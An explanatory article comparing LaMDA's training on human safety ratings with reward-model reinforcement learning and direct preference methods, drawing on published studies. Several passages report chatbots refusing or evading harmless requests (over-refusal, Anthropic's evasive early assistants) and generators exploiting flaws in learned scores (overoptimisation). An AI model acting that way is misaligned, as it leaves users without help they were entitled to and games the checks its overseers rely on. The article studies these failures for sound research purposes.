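# Training chatbots on human safety ratings, compared with reward-model methods

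## What is the difference between training on safety ratings and training through a reward model?

Companies that build chatbots pay people to judge the replies. Some ask for a verdict on a single reply, such as "unsafe", while others ask which of two replies to the same message is better. Developers can use either kind of judgement to train a filter that blocks bad replies before a user sees them, to adjust the chatbot's own language model, or to train a second model whose scores then guide the chatbot's training. The last method is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that OpenAI presented RLHF as crucial to the success of the first ChatGPT. For LaMDA, a family of dialogue models from 2022, Google instead collected verdicts on single replies and used them to grade and filter what the model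 produced.

### From raw text to a chatbot

A chatbot of this kind begins with pre-training. Developers train a neural network on a vast quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, the pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush's name, then with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Pre-training also does not separate safe text from unsafe text. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), who used 1.56 trillion words to pre-train their model, point out in *LaMDA* that a corpus like theirs contains both, so a model that imitates it will produce both.

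Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model still trains on next-token prediction, but with a much smaller set of chosen examples, usually requests with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by contractors, to fine-tune InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT.

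In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can check and score answers in some fields, such as mathematics, but no program can compute whether a reply about someone's medication is safe and useful. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) give the lack of such an automatic check as the reason for using human judgement in training.

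### One question, two replies

Suppose a user asks whether mixing bleach with an ammonia-based glass cleaner will remove bathroom grime faster. The *generator*, the language model that writes the chatbot's replies, produces two candidates. Reply A warns that the mixture gives off toxic gas and suggests using one product, rinsing well and opening a window. Reply B recommends mixing the two in equal parts.

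A *safety rating* is a person's judgement of one reply by itself. Asked about each reply separately, the rater says that reply B breaks a safety rule and reply A does not. A *comparison* is a person's choice of the better (or worse) of two replies to the same conversation. Here most people would choose A as the better one. Sometimes people are asked to choose the worse reply instead. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers provoke their models into bad behaviour and pick the more harmful of two replies, so those workers would have picked B.

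Safety ratings and comparisons record different information. If a rater marks two replies "safe", the data doesn't show which one the rater would rather receive. A comparison records that preference, but it produces a winner even when both replies are dangerous. If reply A had recommended mixing the products with the window open, it might still have beaten B, and the data would not show that A was also unsafe. Glaese and colleagues addressed this problem in their own comparisons by letting raters mark a whole set of replies as low quality.

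People cannot check every reply before it is sent, so developers use safety ratings to train a *safety classifier*, a model that predicts whether a rater would call a reply safe. After enough examples, it can grade replies that no person has seen, including a reply C that recommends bleach and vinegar. *Classifier filtering* uses those grades while the chatbot is running. The system samples several replies, discards the ones that the classifier scores as unsafe, and sends the best of the rest. The generator itself need not change, so it may keep proposing reply B. The user stays safe only as long as the classifier catches that reply and the batch contains at least one acceptable reply.

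A *reward model* also learns from human judgements and can score any reply, but further training then tries to raise that score. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of human values. In *reward-model reinforcement learning*, the generator produces fresh replies to the cleaning question and many others, the reward model scores them, and the training shifts the generator towards replies like A. Over time it should stop proposing B at all. Developers can combine this training with sampling several replies and ranking them. According to Glaese and colleagues, sampling and ranking takes a lot of computation each time a user writes, while reinforcement learning takes a lot once, during training, and adds none to each reply.

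In *direct optimisation*, the developer puts the human judgements into the generator's training loss, the quantity that training reduces, without training a separate model to score responses. If raters preferred response A to response B, training raises the probability of A relative to that of B.

### What can go wrong

Any learned score is a stand-in for human opinion, and a generator trained to raise it will drift towards whatever the scorer happens to rate highly. Developers therefore add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the generator's reply probabilities move away from those of its starting version. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler measure of distance between two probability distributions. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the generator near the kind of reply on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves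 variety. Without it, the generator could attach the same stock warning to every household question.

*Overoptimisation* means training a chatbot to raise a learned score until the score no longer tracks people's judgments. If raters tended to prefer replies with warnings, a reward model may score each extra warning a little higher, and the chatbot may learn to answer a question about bleach with far more warnings than users want. Bai and colleagues looked for the point where overoptimisation begins by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained a chatbot against one reward model and used the other as a check. The two agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores than the one held back. Because the check was also a learned model, this test could detect errors specific to one reward model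 but would miss any that both shared.

*Over-refusal* is declining or evading harmless requests. Suppose reply D to the cleaning question is "I can't help with questions about chemicals." It breaks no safety rule, so a rater who looks only for violations will pass it, but the user still does not know that the mixture is dangerous. Bai and colleagues found that scorers trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply, and the reverse was true of scorers trained mainly on helpfulness. Scorers trained on a mixture of both kinds of data could judge both qualities.

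The remaining two terms concern the data. *Coverage* is the range of conversations and kinds of harm that the rated data contain. A data set with many conversations about cleaning products may have none about insults or bad legal advice. When Glaese and colleagues tested Sparrow, their question-answering chatbot at DeepMind, they found that training had not reduced violations of several rules, including those on stereotypes, insults and medical advice. They suspect that one cause was that they had gathered less data on those rules, to spare their raters.

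*Response coverage* is the degree to which the rated replies include those the generator will produce after training. Raters may have judged A and B, both two sentences long. If the trained generator answers with a full table of which products react with which, the old judgements are of little use in assessing whether that table is right. Bai and colleagues addressed this by giving their crowdworkers newly trained models and updating both the scorers and the generator roughly once a week.

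### The form of a judgement and its use

Descriptions of this field often treat what to ask raters and how to use their answers as a single decision. LaMDA used ratings with a filter and InstructGPT used comparisons with a reward model, but ratings have also been used with reward models, and comparisons with filters.

Sparrow is the clearest case of one model serving as both a safety classifier and a reward model. Its raters tried to make the chatbot break a stated rule, such as one against offering financial advice, and then reported whether it had. Glaese and colleagues trained the model on these verdicts to estimate the probability of a violation, then added its output to the reward in reinforcement learning.

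Direct optimisation also works with both comparisons and labels on single replies. Rafailov and colleagues designed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for comparisons. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each reply.

| What the rater gives | Filtering of sampled replies | Direct optimisation | Reward-model reinforcement learning |
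|---|---|---|---|
| A rating of one reply | LaMDA | KTO | Sparrow's rule model |
| A comparison of replies | Anthropic's rejection sampling | DPO | InstructGPT |

Two of the cells need a comment. KTO accepts any yes-or-no verdict, so its labels can express safety but do not have to. Anthropic's rejection sampling, which Bai and colleagues used to gather part of their data, samples several replies and keeps the one that a comparison-trained scorer ranks highest. That scorer has no natural line between safe and unsafe because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, adding the same amount to the scores of all replies to a prompt leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. The scores can therefore rank replies to the bleach question, but a score of zero does not separate safe replies from unsafe ones. A system that must be able to reject every candidate needs ratings, or some other evidence of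 where the line falls.

Real systems also combine different kinds of feedback and different ways of using it. Sparrow's developers collected comparisons between replies as well as judgments of whether a reply broke a rule. They used the models trained on this data both to rank replies and to train the generator.

### Anthropic's contrast with LaMDA

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic named LaMDA as one of the two projects most similar to theirs, but with different methods. LaMDA's raters gave absolute ratings, while Anthropic's crowdworkers made comparisons. LaMDA's developers used a mix of supervised learning techniques to train the model both to write replies and to grade them, while Anthropic used reinforcement learning. Glaese and colleagues, at a third laboratory, also described LaMDA as using absolute scores, with supervised learning and ranking instead of reinforcement learning.

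LaMDA's method and Anthropic's reinforcement learning are in different rows and different columns of the table, because they differ in both the form of the human judgements and how training uses them. If a test had found that Anthropic's assistant gave fewer dangerous answers about cleaning products, the reason could have been that comparisons carry more information than ratings, that reinforcement learning makes better use of judgements of any form, or both. A better result for LaMDA would have been just as hard to explain.

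Other differences make the two methods harder to compare. The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), while Anthropic's largest had 52 billion. LaMDA could also use a search tool. Google's raters worked from written safety objectives, while Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful. Anthropic refreshed its data weekly. The companies also measured safety differently. Google reported the share of replies that its raters found safe, while Anthropic reported relative scores from head-to-head comparisons of its own models, which cannot be converted into a share of safe replies.

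So we can't tell from the published results of the two systems which choice mattered. An experiment could test this by keeping the generator, the conversations and the raters the same and changing one choice in the table at a time, for instance by using the same ratings first in a filter and then as a reward.

### Two meanings of "direct"

Writers also call some of these methods "direct", and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

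In the loose sense, a direct method trains the language model on people's feedback itself, usually by supervised learning. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, separates such methods from those that first train a model to stand in for the human judge, and it classes LaMDA as direct. Direct methods include fine-tuning on replies that people approved, and even reinforcement learning with human scores as the reward. They also include systems with a learned scorer, since LaMDA uses a single network both to write replies and to predict their ratings. Training such a network on an "unsafe" rating for reply B teaches it to predict "unsafe" after B, but does not by itself train it to write B less often.

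In the strict sense, "direct" training uses no separately trained scorer. Rafailov and colleagues use the word this way for DPO, which needs neither an explicit reward model nor reinforcement learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise calls DPO's use of human preferences "more direct" because the generator trains on them with no reward model in between. One can still compute an implied reward for any reply from the trained generator and its starting version, but nobody trains a second model to produce it. LaMDA does not meet this strict definition, which is the only one the term "direct optimisation" fits.

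The loose sense therefore covers how LaMDA learned from its safety ratings, while the strict sense covers whether human judgements can train a chatbot with no reward model. Experiments comparing the approaches may involve either sense, because the "direct" method is sometimes supervised fine-tuning on approved replies and sometimes DPO or a related method. A result for one does not carry over to the other. However developers use the judgements, they still have to decide whether to collect ratings or comparisons, how to divide the rating budget, and whether users or AI graders should replace paid raters.

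## How did Google's LaMDA learn from safety ratings?

Google used its safety ratings to train LaMDA to grade replies for safety. It then used the grades to discard unsafe candidate replies during a conversation and to choose the text on which the generator trained. Unlike reward-model reinforcement learning, this training did not optimize the generator to produce replies with higher safety scores.

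### Earlier chatbots with a safety classifier

Google had already used this kind of filter on Meena, an earlier chatbot. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) describes an additional classifier that removed potentially sensitive or toxic candidate replies while Meena was running.

To get better data for training such a classifier, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook asked crowdworkers to goad a bot into offensive replies over 14-turn conversations and tag each reply as safe or unsafe (*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, 2020). Three other people then checked the labels. The data set, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 dialogues. It contains bots' replies under provocation and the conversations that led up to them, whereas earlier safety data consisted mostly of single messages by people, such as personal attacks in Wikipedia comments.

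When the classifier flagged a message, Facebook's system sent a stock apology or changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics. Xu and colleagues also tried to build a chatbot that needed no classifier once it was in use, because a filter takes extra computation and anyone who downloads an open model can remove it. Wherever the classifier flagged the last message or the answer to it in the generator's training conversations, they replaced the answer with a safe line, then trained the generator on the altered text. Google kept the filter for LaMDA and also cleaned the generator's training text, but it removed the turns that failed instead of replacing them.

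### The written rules

Google's team wrote a three-part list of things that a LaMDA reply should never do, based on the company's published AI principles. The first part, on harm, covers violent content, instructions for harmful activities, explicit sexual descriptions and shocking profanity. It also covers financial advice, medical advice, and anything that promotes alcohol or gambling. The second part covers unfairness to groups of people, including slurs, stereotypes and claims that one group is inferior to another. The third covers misinformation and statements that a reader could take as support for a political party or candidate.

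These rules define safety broadly. They forbid a sensible tip about retirement savings as well as instructions for a violent assault. Read literally, they even forbid the helpful answer to the question about bleach in the previous section, because they rule out advice on "how dangerous an activity is". LaMDA's safety scores therefore measure how often people thought it followed these rules, and a reply that failed was not necessarily dangerous.

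### Collecting and rating the conversations

People including Google employees, volunteers and paid crowdworkers held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, each with five to ten exchanges. Google warned them that the chatbot had no safety filter. In some sessions they could talk about anything, and in others they chose a topic they considered controversial or uncomfortable. In the adversarial sessions they tried on every turn to provoke an unsafe reply, and continued for up to ten exchanges if the first five had produced none.

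A separate group of 116 crowdworkers in the United States then rated the chatbot's replies. Beforehand, Thoppilan and colleagues tried out the task on ten people and had four specialists judge 100 conversations as a reference for checking the crowdworkers' answers. Three raters judged each reply in the context of the conversation so far, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether it violated each safety objective.

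A reply received a safety score of 1 if, for each objective, at least two of the three raters answered "no", and 0 otherwise. A "maybe" counted against the reply, so two "maybe" answers on the same objective were enough to fail it. Objections under different objectives were not combined. If one rater considered a reply harmful, another biased and the third misinformation, each objective still had two "no" answers, so the reply scored 1 even though all three raters thought it broke a rule.

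The raters judged 48,348 replies, of which 41,810 (86%) counted as safe. Of the rest, 5,570 had a label for harm, 2,560 for bias and 1,260 for misinformation. These labels add up to more than the 6,538 unsafe replies because many replies broke more than one kind of rule. The classifier also had far fewer examples of misinformation than of harm, since under 3% of all replies were labelled as misinformation.

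Google collected quality ratings in much the same way, from 6,400 longer conversations. Five raters judged whether each reply was sensible, specific to the conversation and interesting, and three had to say "yes" for it to pass. The specificity rating was meant to catch empty answers. Thoppilan and colleagues cite a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", yet scores 70% on sensibleness, better than some large dialogue models.

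### One network that writes and grades

Google trained a single LaMDA network both to write replies and to rate them by formatting every training example as a line of text. An example for writing replies consists of a conversation, a marker and a reply, such as "What's up? RESPONSE not much." Google computed the loss only on the words after the marker, so the network learned to write only the reply.

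An example for the safety classifier adds the name of the attribute and the raters' verdict: "What's up? RESPONSE not much. UNSAFE 0". The zero means that the reply is not unsafe. This time the loss covers only the rating at the end, and it equals

−log P(0 | conversation, reply, UNSAFE),

where P is the probability that the network gives to the correct rating. If the network gives the zero a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives the zero only 0.2, the loss is about 1.61, and training changes the network more strongly. The quality ratings have the same form, with endings such as "SENSIBLE 1" or "INTERESTING 0".

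The loss in these examples excludes the words of the reply, so Google could include a vile reply with the label "UNSAFE 1" without training the network to write it.

Using one network also means that grading takes little extra computation. By the time LaMDA has written a reply, it has already processed the conversation and the reply, so grading requires processing only a few more tokens for the attribute's name and the rating.

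### Filtering and ranking three replies

LaMDA's filter discards any candidate reply whose estimated probability of being safe, P(safe), falls below a threshold. The system then ranks the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and sends the one with the highest total, which can be at most 5. Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness three times the weight of the other two because this worked well across their measures.

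In one of the published conversations, a user asks for Ford's share price and then asks whether to buy the stock. LaMDA replies, "It's hard to say. You might want to consult a financial advisor." The table compares this reply with two invented alternatives. All the probabilities and the threshold of 0.80 are also invented.

| Candidate reply | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Quality score | Outcome |
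|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, buy now. The new trucks will push it past $20." | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 4.25 | Discarded |
| "It's hard to say. You might want to consult a financial advisor." | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 3.60 | Sent |
| "Ford makes cars." | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.55 | Ranked second |

The share tip has the highest quality score, but the filter removes it before the ranking starts. Extra safety doesn't raise the rank of a reply that has passed the filter, so "Ford makes cars" loses even though it is slightly safer than the winning reply.

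If the system had added P(safe) to the quality score instead of filtering on safety first, the share tip would have won by 4.60 to 4.57. A larger weight on safety would reverse that result, but in a weighted sum, high enough quality can always make up for some loss of safety. A threshold prevents this by rejecting any response whose safety score falls below it, regardless of quality.

Someone still has to choose the threshold, and a higher one blocks more unsafe replies but also more harmless ones. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that different applications could use different thresholds. In describing the procedure, they don't specify what the system should send if every candidate reply fails, a case in which Facebook's chatbot used stock replies.

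### Cleaning the generator's training text

To improve the generator's replies, Google used the safety and quality classifiers to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training text. It kept 800,000 of them and fine-tuned the generator on those. Human raters had judged about 48,000 replies for safety, and the safety classifier applied what it had learned from those ratings to about fifty times as many turns.

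The dialogue in the pre-training text came from public forums, so the generator was imitating selected conversations between people. It received no feedback on its own replies, which limits what this step could correct. For instance, Thoppilan and colleagues observed that LaMDA sometimes made up details about the user or repeatedly promised to answer a question later. Removing bad forum posts addresses such problems only indirectly, since the posts may not contain them.

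Xu and colleagues also objected to cleaning because a generator trained only on inoffensive text may not learn how to answer offensive messages. Their own models often copied the user's words. They therefore replaced bad answers instead of deleting the whole example. LaMDA's pre-training data included plenty of unsafe text, so it had already been exposed to hostile language. But in the rated adversarial conversations, the loss covered only the ratings, so the network learned from them to recognise bad answers to hostile users. It had to learn how to write good answers from the cleaned forum text.

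### Is this direct training?

Owain Evans writes in *Notes on Google's LaMDA paper*, which he calls rough, that LaMDA's classifier "is like a reward model". The comparison is fair for the classifier itself, because a developer could have used its scores as a reward, as Sparrow's developers used theirs.

The difference is that LaMDA uses the score to select which forum posts stay in the training text or which finished replies the system may send, rather than to reinforce the generator's own replies. Evans points out that selecting from the original training text also distinguishes LaMDA from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that uses web search to answer questions. As far as he could tell, both systems sampled several answers and picked among them.

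Evans also considered a step that Google did not take, in which LaMDA would write many answers, train on the best ones and repeat the process. He doubted that this would work yet, because LaMDA still fell well short of people in backing up its claims, but he thought it might work with a model two to four times as large. This loop would have trained the generator on its own replies according to their scores, which is close to reinforcement learning.

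LaMDA's training is therefore direct only in the loose sense described earlier. One advantage over training against a score is that the generator was never trained to raise its safety score, so it had little opportunity to learn the classifier's weaknesses. But if the classifier wrongly passes an unsafe reply that is also specific and interesting, the system will tend to rank it first among the candidates.

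### What the training achieved

Thoppilan and colleagues tested models of three sizes, with and without fine-tuning. These are the percentages of replies that raters found safe:

| Parameters | Pre-training only | LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8 | 93.8 |
| 8 billion | 87.5 | 93.5 |
| 137 billion | 88.0 | 95.2 |

Making the pre-trained model almost 70 times larger raised its safety score by only 3.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning the largest model raised its score by 7.2 points, cutting unsafe replies from 12.0% to 4.8%. The smallest model with fine-tuning was safer than the largest without it. Thoppilan and colleagues expected scale alone to improve safety little, since a larger model still imitates the same mixture of safe and unsafe text.

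"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" also concludes that size and fine-tuning together improve safety significantly. The evidence that size adds to safety after fine-tuning is weaker. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 2-billion one, and the gap between the smallest and largest models was 1.4 points. With 1,458 test replies per model, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 1.7 points if the replies are independent.

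Fine-tuning took much less computing and data than pre-training. Fine-tuning the largest model took 36 hours on 64 chips, while pre-training it took nearly 58 days on 1,024. The researchers put the rated data at less than 0.001% of the pre-training data.

The LaMDA column also includes a later stage of training, in which the model learned to use a search engine and other tools. That stage contributed little to safety. The largest model had already reached a safety score of 94.6% after the safety and quality training.

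It is harder to tell which part of the safety training produced the gain. Thoppilan and colleagues single out the filtering of candidates as a promising method in their summary, but the 94.6% comes from a system that had both the filter and a generator trained on cleaned text, and they give no score for either alone. If the filter produced most of the gain, the generator was still proposing many unsafe replies, but if the cleaned text did, a developer might get nearly the same result without filtering each reply. The gain did not come simply from sampling several replies and picking one, because the pre-trained model did that too, drawing 16 candidates and choosing one by their probability and length.

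Some of the published examples show a clear improvement. Asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the pre-trained model answered "Uranium," while LaMDA told the user to see a doctor. In other examples, the improvement is less clear. When a user mentioned feeling depressed, the pre-trained model suggested a walk, then a friend, and finally a psychiatrist. LaMDA recommended a stand-up comedy show and said the user would then forget about feeling depressed. Thoppilan and colleagues, who selected these examples, acknowledge that some of LaMDA's replies were still problematic.

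LaMDA's replies also remained well below human level on safety. The researchers asked crowdworkers to reply to a sample of the test conversations, with instructions to be safe, sensible and informative, and other people rated the replies. This was not a demanding standard, because the crowdworkers had little training for the task and no incentive to write especially good replies.

### What the test could not measure

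Google tested safety on 1,458 turns from 1,166 adversarial conversations that it had kept out of the training data. Each model wrote the next reply in a recorded conversation, and three crowdworkers rated that reply by the same two-out-of-three rule. Thoppilan and colleagues describe the test set as especially difficult by design. Ordinary users would probably have received unsafe replies less often than LaMDA's 4.8% rate on this test, since most do not spend the whole conversation trying to provoke them.

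In another respect, the test was easier than a real attack. An attacker reads each of the chatbot's answers and adapts the next message to it. People had written the test's provocations during earlier conversations, and nobody followed up on the new model's replies, so the test would have missed any weakness that shows only after several exchanges with that model.

The test also used the same written rules and the same kind of raters as the training. If the rules omitted some harm, the classifier would not have learned to catch it and the test would not have counted it. Thoppilan and colleagues name manipulation of users as a subject for later work.

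A test of this size also could not reveal much about rare harms. If one reply in 5,000 were disastrous, a sample of 1,458 replies would have about a 75% chance of containing none. Thoppilan and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in their data collection, where most participants found common problems and few found unusual ones. They proposed rewarding future participants for finding new kinds of failure.

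The safety score has no penalty for over-refusal either. A chatbot that answered every provocation with "I don't know" would have scored very well. It would have scored poorly on specificity, but Google measured specificity on a different set of 1,477 short conversations. On that set, LaMDA scored 79.0% for specificity, against 49.8% for the pre-trained model. LaMDA was therefore not evasive everywhere, but these scores don't measure how useful it was when someone asked a sensitive question in good faith.

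### Limits of the ratings

Google combined its many safety objectives into one score, which Thoppilan and colleagues call a key limitation. A developer cannot tell from a score of 95.2% whether the remaining failures are mostly insults or mostly medical advice, and cannot relax one rule for a particular product while keeping another strict. The labels also don't record severity. An unwelcome investment tip and instructions for poisoning someone both receive a zero, so the classifier isn't trained to treat the poisoning as worse.

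Raters who judge one reply at a time cannot detect some harms. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that rarely mentions women when it talks about chief executives. No single reply breaks a rule, but the pattern across thousands of replies is biased. Raters would also miss a user slowly becoming dependent on the chatbot. Even with more raters, or more careful ones, someone would have to examine many replies together or follow users over time to detect these harms.

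The rules and the participants were also American, and Thoppilan and colleagues warn against treating the objectives as universal. The participants were not typical of the United States either. Of the conversation writers who answered a survey, 56% were aged 25 to 34 and none was 65 or older. The raters' ages were more evenly spread, with 34% in that age group. The skew among the writers particularly affects coverage, because they decided which topics were sensitive and which provocations to try.

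Finally, Thoppilan and colleagues did not examine how their raters disagreed, and they did little to compare crowdworkers' ratings with those of experts. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a later study that included three people who had worked on LaMDA, did both. The researchers took 350 of the LaMDA conversations and asked 123 people in the United States to answer 16 safety questions about the last reply in each. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings for every conversation. Trust and safety specialists supplied their own label.

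Most of the crowd disagreed with the specialists on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the specialists chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Aroyo and colleagues balanced safe and unsafe conversations in their sample, so 34% is not an error rate for LaMDA's ratings as a whole. But if LaMDA's panels of three were as lenient as this larger crowd, the classifier learned a more permissive standard than Google's specialists would have set. The test would not have revealed this, because crowdworkers rated the test replies too.

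LaMDA's scoring rule may have made the labels even more lenient. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater as finding a reply unsafe if that person answered "yes" to any of the questions, so objections on different grounds added up, whereas LaMDA's rule did not combine them. LaMDA's labels also hid how divided the raters were, since a reply that split them two to one could receive the same score as one on which all three agreed. More raters per reply would have revealed these divisions, but each label would have cost more. Even with more than a hundred raters per reply, Aroyo and colleagues could not fully separate sincere differences of opinion from carelessness or a badly designed task.

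## What does a reward model do with human judgements?

Reward-model reinforcement learning trains the generator to raise a learned score, so the generator can learn to exploit mistakes in the scores as well as to write better replies. Google never trained LaMDA's generator this way.

### Turning choices into scores

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) took a 7-billion-parameter model and replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, r. This number is the model's score for a reply to a given conversation.

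Raters provide choices rather than scores, so training needs a formula that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability. If two replies have the same score, the formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3.

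Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

−log σ(r(preferred reply) − r(other reply)),

averaged over all the comparisons. Take the earlier question about mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, where reply A warns of toxic gas, reply B recommends the mixture, and the rater prefers A. If the reward model puts A one point above B, the loss is 0.31. If it puts B one point above A, the loss is 1.31. When raters disagree, the loss is lowest at the gap that matches their split, so if 73% of them preferred A, the best gap would be 1.

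The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so comparisons alone can't set a line between safe and unsafe replies. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, adding 5 to both gives 7 and 6, and the prediction is still 73%. Bai and colleagues note that the absolute value of a score has no meaning. Before comparing reward models, they shift each model's scores so that the replies in a fixed data set average zero. A reply that scores zero is then average for that data set, and it could still be dangerous if most replies in the set were.

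When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model only on helpfulness comparisons, the probabilities it predicted from gaps between scores closely matched how often people chose each reply. But a single scale of scores also implies probabilities for pairs that nobody has compared. If A is two points above B, and B is two points above C, then A must be four points above C, and people should choose A over C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected the true gap in such cases to be smaller.

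### Training the generator on the scores

Reinforcement learning looks for the generator that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the expected score of the generator's reply y to a prompt x. The second is the KL penalty, where π is the generator in training, π₀ is its starting version, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The KL term averages, over the generator's own replies, the natural logarithm of how much more probable each reply has become since training began. If a reply is now 148 times as probable, the logarithm is about 5, and with β = 0.1 its penalty is half a point. This objective has an exact solution, which DPO uses to avoid training a reward model.

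The missing zero point is a problem for a filter, but not for training a generator to maximize the expected score. Adding 5 to every score raises every possible generator's expected score by 5, so the best generator stays the same.

Both Anthropic and Dai's team used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In one training step, the generator writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished reply, and the system subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the critic, estimates what score to expect. If the critic's estimate was 0.9 and a reply scores 1.5 after the penalty, training makes the tokens in that reply more probable, whereas a score of 0.4 would make them less probable. PPO also limits how much one batch of replies can change the generator. In the version Dai's team used, raising a token's probability by more than 10% brings no further gain.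 The process then repeats with new replies.

The weight of the KL penalty, β, varies widely between projects. Dai and colleagues set it to 0.1. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001, and since the KL term typically stayed below 100, the penalty rarely reached a tenth of a point. They suspected they could have left it out.

### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

For their 2022 study, Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers in the helpfulness task asked for advice, explanations or edited text, and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Those in the harmlessness task tried to provoke the assistant and chose the more harmful reply. Each conversation continued from the chosen reply, so the helpfulness conversations tended to improve and the harmlessness conversations tended to get worse.

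The data came from three generations of the assistant:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Initial assistant, sending the highest-scoring of several replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Assistants trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

The last row comes from about five weeks of the weekly retraining described earlier. Each week, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones. They wanted fresh data because reward models are less reliable among high-scoring replies, which are rare in data from an untrained assistant. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the initial assistant's replies, but only 67% of choices between replies from the later assistants.

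Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh data helped by training two assistants with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. One used only comparisons of the initial assistant's replies, and the other used equal parts from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. Both assistants were trained only on helpfulness data, and the weekly collection included no harmlessness comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that retraining on fresh conversations makes an assistant more helpful, but it does not test whether it also makes the assistant safer.

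### Why the assistant became evasive

As described earlier, a reward model trained on one of Anthropic's two aims, helpfulness and harmlessness, did much worse than chance on the other. If a model trained on harmlessness had learned nothing about helpfulness, it would pick the more helpful reply about half the time. A score far below that means it learned to prefer less helpful replies. A likely cause is that refusing often wins comparisons of harmlessness and loses comparisons of helpfulness.

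Larger reward models were less affected by the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest reward model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion.

The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also affected the trained assistants. Earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. Their measurements fit this account, since the assistant's harmlessness scores had reached the top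 of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within it.

The instruction to choose the more harmful reply made the problem worse. It let the crowdworkers explore how badly a conversation could go, but after the first exchange the data contained little evidence of what a very good answer to a hostile user would look like. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that could act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it, but from their data it mostly learned what to avoid.

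They partly fixed the evasiveness by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also recommended that future workers choose the better reply even when trying to provoke harmful ones. In early trials, however, some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while picking the least harmful one.

The final assistant was very helpful and much less harmful than one trained only to be helpful, and crowdworkers found the helpful-only assistant far easier to provoke. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues caution that many of the writers' questions were easy. About 20 workers supplied most of the comparisons behind these results. The judgements were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, where guessing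 would give 50%.

### Safe RLHF adds a safety rating

Like Anthropic, Dai and colleagues at Peking University separated helpfulness from harmlessness, but they also asked whether each reply was safe. Their 70 annotators first checked every reply against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, and marked it "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. They then compared replies to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

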